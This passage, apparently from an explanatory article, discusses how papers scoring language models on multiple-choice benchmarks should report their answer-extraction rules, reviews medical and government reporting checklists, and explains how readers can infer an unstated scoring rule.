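For each benchmark, they also calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the rankings of their seven systems when accessed through websites and through APIs. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. The same measure can compare the rankings under two extraction rules, but it can stay high even when the top model changes, which is the change readers care about most. If the top two of 15 models swap places and the rest stay the same, the correlation is still 0.996. A paper that reports it should also name the models that changed places.

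### What a paper should state

A reader who wants to judge or repeat the scoring needs the following:

- the main extraction rule and the reason for choosing it
- when the evaluators fixed the rule, and any later changes
- how many responses they coded N, and whether those counted as wrong
- the scores by letter and by content
- the mismatch rate
- the four-cell table for each model
- the agreement between coders, or the results of an extractor audit
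- the exact search patterns, extraction prompts or coding instructions
- the raw responses, with both codes for each

All of this except the responses and patterns fits into a paragraph and a small table. The treatment of N can affect the score considerably. The original program for MMLU-Pro inserts a random answer when it finds none, while Indeed's version marks the response wrong. In Indeed's tests, 31% of Llama 3 8B's responses to biology questions had no extractable answer when the prompt asked for reasoning. Random answers would have added at least three points on average to the model's biology score.

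Those responses also made reasoning look harmful. Llama 3 8B scored 46.2% with reasoning and 63.6% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −19.9 to −14.8 points. But only 2% of the responses without reasoning lacked an extractable answer. In most of the failed responses, the model said it was ready for the question, although the prompt already contained it. Among responses with an answer, the scores were about 67% with reasoning and 65% without it. Readers can work out these two scores because Indeed published the share of correctly formatted responses beside each original score. The two groups may contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning helps, but it does show that a narrow confidence interval doesn't protect against formatting problems.

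Exact patterns are worth printing because a description in words can hide a mistake. Indeed's main pattern matches "the answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. As printed, it doesn't require the letter to stand alone, so it extracts B from "The answer is Berlin", and B is Madrid in the question about the capital of France. This probably happened rarely because the prompt asked for a letter in brackets, but nobody could have spotted the mistake from the phrase "we extracted the final letter".

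Some tests also have more than one official way of scoring. Polverini and colleagues scored the physics test with the basic key instead of an advanced one that links the answers to certain items. With linked scoring, changing how one answer is coded could change the credit for another item, so researchers should report which key they used.

For the invented study, a methods paragraph could read:

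We scored answers by content to estimate subject knowledge, and we fixed this rule before scoring any responses. Responses that yielded no single option (N = 4) counted as wrong. Accuracy was 72% by content, 63% by letter and 60% when both had to be right. The letter and content codes differed in 40 of 200 responses (20%). Of these, 24 were right by content only, 6 by letter only and 10 by neither. Of the 160 responses where the codes matched, 120 were right. Two coders, working without the answer key, coded every response by content (κ = 0.86). Our repository contains the prompt, coding instructions, responses and item-level codes.

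A study that used a program would replace the sentence about the coders with the audit results, including how many audited responses were mismatches.

### What existing guidance covers

Medical researchers have written the most detailed checklists for studies of chatbots. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, reviewed 137 studies and found that few published their raw prompts and responses. Their checklist, CHART, has 12 items and 39 subitems. It requires researchers to provide every response, define the standard for a correct one, and describe how they evaluated the chatbot, including who evaluated it and whether they knew which chatbot they were judging.

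CHART has no item on how to match a free-text answer to an option, so "We compared the answers with the key" could pass as a description of the evaluation. This omission is understandable in a checklist for health advice, which is mostly open text. CHART's requirement to provide all the responses is still valuable because it lets readers apply a different scoring rule.

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) leave the same gap in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, which is more surprising because their checklist is specifically for studies of accuracy. They ask for prompts that a reader can copy and paste, the settings that control randomness and the number of attempts at each question. Authors must also explain how they combined several responses, for example by majority vote or by accepting one correct answer among several.

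That last item, how to combine repeated attempts, can change the score a great deal. If three independent attempts each have a 70% chance of being right, accepting any correct one gives a score of 97%, while a majority vote gives 78%. But before combining the answers, the scorer has to decide which option the model chose in each. The checklist doesn't cover that step, since Park and colleagues concentrate on what influences the model's output.

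A newer checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), has 44 items in six sections. The extraction rule clearly belongs in the section on evaluating outputs.

Government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals more directly with automated scoring. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, keeping full logs together with the scoring configuration, and reading transcripts for formatting errors and misunderstood instructions. An evaluator who did all this would probably notice mismatches, though a representative sample may contain very few.

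The Network's guide doesn't mention conflicts between letter and content, so two evaluators could both follow it and score "A. Paris" differently. It recommends giving evaluations version numbers, with a new first digit after a significant design change. Switching from scoring by letter to scoring by content warrants a new first digit if it can move a score by nine points.

The guide builds on AI 800-2, a US draft on which NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026. One of the draft's three main sections covers analyzing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

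### Reading a paper with one score and no rule

Most published scores come without a stated extraction rule, but a reader can often narrow down the possibilities.

- What did the prompt ask for? If it allowed only a letter, the evaluators almost certainly scored by letter. If it allowed free text, look for example responses in the appendix.
- Who or what read the answers? Text patterns usually mean scoring by letter. If a language model extracted the answers, look for its prompt.
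- Do the options contain lettered arrows, graphs or drawings? The largest known differences come from a test with many of these.
- Did the evaluators leave out unanswered items? Simple arithmetic sometimes reveals this. With 200 items and one run each, every possible score is a multiple of 0.5%. A reported score of 64.3% is therefore impossible, but 126 right out of 196 gives exactly that, which suggests that four responses are missing.
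- Could the rule change the paper's conclusion? A lead of 30 points would almost certainly survive. A lead of three points might not, particularly if the models are older or the options are pictures.
- Did the other side of the comparison use the same rule? Scores copied from another paper, or from students who marked an answer sheet, may not have.
- Are the responses available? Reading a random 100 of them takes an hour or two. If none is a mismatch, the true rate is probably below 3%, and switching rules would then move the score by less than three points.

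If the conclusion depends on a difference of a few points between the models and their responses aren't available, the reader can ask the researchers for the responses. Until the researchers reply, it is safer to treat the models as equally good.
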